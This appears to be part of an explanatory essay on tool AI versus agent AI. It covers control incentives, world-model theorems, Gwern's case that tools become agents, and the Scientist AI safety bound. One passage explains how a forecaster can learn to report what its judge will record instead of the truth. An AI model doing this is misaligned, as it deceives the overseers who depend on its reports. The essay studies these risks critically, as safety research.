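An engineer adds one line of code that picks the setting with the lower number. The gates now open after every storm report and stay shut otherwise, and the street floods on about 6% of nights instead of 30%.

The forecaster and the extra line have a control incentive on the flood when treated as one system scored on whether the street stays dry. If the gates were open after a storm report but the river behaved as though they were shut, the risk would be 79% instead of 10%. The forecaster alone has no such incentive if it was trained only on old records of gate settings that people had chosen. The extra line alone has none either if its score is just the number it picks, as with the action-picking part of the Q-learner.

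A defender of tool AI can accept all of this, because the argument was only about the tool. Keeping the parts separate helps the town because the goal is written in one line, where anyone can read it, change it or replace it with a human operator. Scientist AI depends on the same arrangement. Bengio and colleagues put any agency the system needs into code that people can audit, but they don't claim to have shown that agents built this way are safe.

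The scaffold sometimes has to choose a forecast when more than one would come true, or when none would. Suppose that any forecast above 50% counts as a warning. In the town where every warning causes a flood, forecasts of 5% and 100% would both come true when the gauge reports no storm. The Predictor's accuracy cannot settle which one to publish, so the scaffold needs another rule, for example to pick the forecast with the lower flood risk. In the town where every warning averts a flood, no forecast after a storm report would come true. One rule that the paper allows is to publish the forecast that comes closest to being true, which here is 50%. That forecast triggers no action and leaves a 79% chance of a flood, so the designers would have to notice the problem and write a better rule.

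The guardrail has a similar gap because it judges answers one at a time. If each of thirty answers multiplied the odds of a disaster by 1.1, every answer might pass, but together they would multiply the odds by about 17. Bengio and colleagues treat the safety of the whole sequence as a separate condition that somebody must check or assume.

People now also build most AI agents by joining a predictor to a chooser. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which a program gives a language model a goal and a list of tools, the model writes text that names an action, and the program carries out the action and adds the result to the next prompt. The goal doesn't have to come from a person. Levine reports that in a July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, hundreds of AI agents were pursuing a goal that another AI agent had given them.

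Leaving the choice to people does not always help. If the dam's operators always use whichever setting has the lower forecast, the river behaves just as it would under the one-line program. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that a system that only gives advice can still shape what people believe and which options they consider, and that people who rely on it may stop checking.

People can easily check two gate settings, but if they ask for the best of millions of plans, they see only that one, and its summary might leave out the main drawback. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the AI may itself be its users' most effective resource, so the best plan could be to let it carry out the task as an agent.

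### World models without steering

Another worry is that a useful tool would need all the information an agent has, so the distinction would hardly matter. Two theorems seem to support this.

In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that a system which adapts well to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Levine explains the proof as a way of extracting the model from the system's choices. The flood forecaster shows how this works. Suppose an experimenter can set the probability of a storm to any value $\alpha$, and tells the forecaster what it is. The gauge then reports a storm. An optimal forecaster says "flood" if a correct report is more likely than a false alarm, so with a gauge that is right with probability $g$, it switches its answer when

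$$\alpha g=(1-\alpha)(1-g),\qquad\text{that is, when}\quad \alpha=1-g.$$

If the forecaster switches at $\alpha=0.1$, the experimenter can infer that the gauge is right 90% of the time without testing the gauge. By repeating this for other variables, the experimenter can recover the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that influences the score. If the system is only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximately correct.

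The theorem makes strong assumptions. The experimenter must know the system's objective, and the system must know which change is in force and respond almost optimally to every possible change. A frozen policy of repeating the gauge does not qualify, because it would repeat the gauge even at $\alpha=0$. The restatement by Friedl and colleagues also requires that no single policy be best in every version of the environment and that no variable be both downstream of the decision and upstream of the score.

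The last condition answers the worry because it rules out the kind of variable that a control incentive on the world requires. The 2024 theorem therefore covers just those systems whose only control incentive is on their own score. This includes the forecaster with a drawer but not the one in the town with the dam, although Friedl and colleagues cite a later partial extension to cases like the second. The theorem shows how much a system can know without having a reason to steer the world, and it does not show that knowledge leads to steering.

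A companion theorem from 2025, by Richens, Everitt and others, covers systems that do steer. If an agent can pursue a wide range of multi-step goals, an algorithm can extract from its policy the probabilities of how the environment responds to its actions. Levine reports that the error in these probabilities shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for goals with $n$ steps in sequence, so making the goals four times as long halves the error. This holds even for agents that usually fail.

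Both theorems show that good performance implies the system has knowledge. Neither implies that the system will use that knowledge to change anything. But knowledge does make steering easier. Once a forecaster can predict how the gates affect the river, a single line of code can turn it into a controller, so the better the tool, the more it matters who can connect something to it.

### Why developers build agents anyway

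Even if tools are possible, people may prefer agents. The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools, giving one reason about economics and one about intelligence.

The economic reason is that people slow things down. If human checking takes half the time of each decision in a trading system, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. Checking may also stop improving the result. In chess, people who teamed up with programs at first chose most of the moves themselves, then picked from the program's suggestions, and by around 2007 were losing games through their own errors. Users of a route planner also care more about arriving than about getting directions.

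The argument about intelligence is that acting helps a system learn. A system that chooses its data, its experiments and how to use its computing time can learn more with less data and computing time. Gwern adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, given enough experience to learn when acting helps.

Some of the actions in Gwern's examples are internal, such as a neural network concentrating on one part of an image. Others resemble the choice between two gauges made by the forecaster, which had a control incentive on its reading but not on the river. A tool could take either kind of action without gaining a reason to steer the outside world, as long as its searches have no side effects there. Bengio and colleagues allow such searches, provided that any learned component that selects them is rewarded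 for better predictions and not for effects elsewhere. Gwern's argument is strongest where learning requires changing the world. For example, the town can find out what its warnings do only by withholding some of them, and a tool would have to ask people to run that experiment.

The history of language models fits the economic argument better than the one about intelligence. The models first gained broad abilities by predicting existing text, without taking any actions. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* suggests that this worked so well because human writing already records the results of people's trial and error. Developers then turned these predictors into agents. The If Anyone Builds It campaign page *Aren’t AIs just tools?* says they did so because agents make business sense and users want them.

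By late 2026, agents are ordinary consumer products. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) describes Meta's Muse, which gives each user's agent its own virtual computer and email address, and OpenClaw, which runs a similar assistant on the user's own machine. These agents keep their memories from one task to the next and can also work for longer. Levine reports that in May 2026 the best systems succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person sixteen hours. The length of task that systems can complete at that success rate has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster recently.

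This trend also weakens the reply to the problem of composition. Developers increasingly train agents on the results of their actions, and *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* argues that this moves decisions, such as when to stop or which tool to use, from the surrounding code into the trained model. The goal is then no longer written where anyone can read it. The paper predicts that this will continue unless someone deliberately works against it.

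So Gwern was largely right about what companies would build. Tools could still be built and be useful, though, and LawZero no longer needs them to replace agents. A tool used as a guardrail would assess an agent's proposed actions and block the dangerous ones. It would not have to do the agent's job, and because it is software, it could avoid most of the delay of human checking. But it would have to predict harm well, and LawZero's published case does not include a test of whether it can.

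### Tracking the truth or the judge

Incentives describe what all optimal policies for an objective have in common, but a trained system may have learned to pursue a different one, as the CoinRun agents did when they ran past the coin to the end of the level. Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this problem. If two objectives have the same optimal policies in every training situation but very different ones elsewhere, a training method that accepts any optimal system may produce one that competently pursues the wrong objective.

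This matters most for a tool when people supply its labels. Suppose the town has no instrument in the street, and an inspector records each morning whether it flooded. The forecaster's score now depends on whether its forecast matches the record:

$$\text{storm}\to\text{flood}\to\text{inspector's record}\to\text{score}.$$

The inspector does not work on Sundays and writes "no flood". If the forecaster knows what day it is, its best forecast for every Sunday is "no flood", even after a storm report, when the real risk is 79%. Friedl and colleagues call such a mistake *learnable* because, given what the system observes, what the judge will probably say differs from what is probably true. Using the 2024 theorem, they prove that if the judge makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that adapts optimally will report the judge's verdict instead of the truth. Such a system must have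 an accurate model of the world, so its false answers are dishonest rather than mistaken.

Random mistakes do less damage. If the inspector gets one record in ten wrong at random, "flood" still matches the record 74% of the time after a storm report, so it remains the best yes-or-no forecast. A forecaster that outputs probabilities would be slightly off, giving 74% instead of 79%.

Now suppose the inspector worked every day during training and made no mistakes, but starts taking Sundays off afterwards. "Match the flood" and "match the record" led to the same forecast on every training night, so both earned the same score. Training may have produced an honest forecaster or one that predicts what the inspector will write. The two differ only on Sundays, when there is no reliable record to show which one it produced. This is the impossibility result for *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem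 of getting a system to report what it believes about things its developers cannot check.

The causal diagram does not distinguish these two forecasters. Both respond to the storm, and neither can influence the flood or the record. If the inspector read the forecast before going out, the diagram would have an additional arrow from the forecast to the record, and there would be a control incentive on the inspector's verdict. A chatbot whose users rate its answers is in this position.

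The impossibility theorem assumes that training does not favour any one of the systems that perform optimally on the training situations, and that the judge errs in at least one situation outside them. Under these assumptions, training may produce the system that predicts the judge, but the theorem does not estimate how often. Real training probably does favour some systems, perhaps simpler ones, and researchers could also inspect what happens inside a model instead of relying on its answers. Other assumptions make the problem easier than it really is, such as that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables and that every question has a clear meaning.

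Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues concede that they have not fully solved the problem, but their design gives training a basis for distinguishing what happened from what the inspector recorded. The Predictor has to explain the inspector's records along with everything else in its data. If residents file insurance claims after every Sunday storm, the simplest explanation is that the street flooded and the inspector stayed home. Users can then ask whether the street flooded, rather than what the inspector wrote. This only works if the data contain such independent evidence and the Predictor's factual statements mean what people take them to mean. Beliefs that the system cannot put into words could also stay hidden.

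For the remaining risk, they offer a bound instead of a guarantee. Call a Predictor *dangerous* if using it with its guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set limit. Group all possible Predictors by how well they do on the training objective. Let $R$ be the largest fraction of dangerous ones in any group before training, and let $C$ be the most that training can multiply the fraction in a group. Then

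$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor})\le C\,R.$$

The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the argument depends on whether $C$ and $R$ are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their illustration, it requires a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They argue that $C$ is small because nothing in consequence-invariant training favours dangerous Predictors.

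The illustration assumes that errors are independent, though the theorem does not, and the inspector example shows why that assumption is risky. A forecaster that has learned to predict the record is wrong every time a Sunday storm report is followed by a flood. These errors all come from one habit, so a thousand of them are hardly less likely than ten. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their argument weakens if harmful errors occur together in ways that the training objective barely penalises. They propose training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar training scores. This search could refute the claim that $R$ is small if it found many, but it could not prove the claim.
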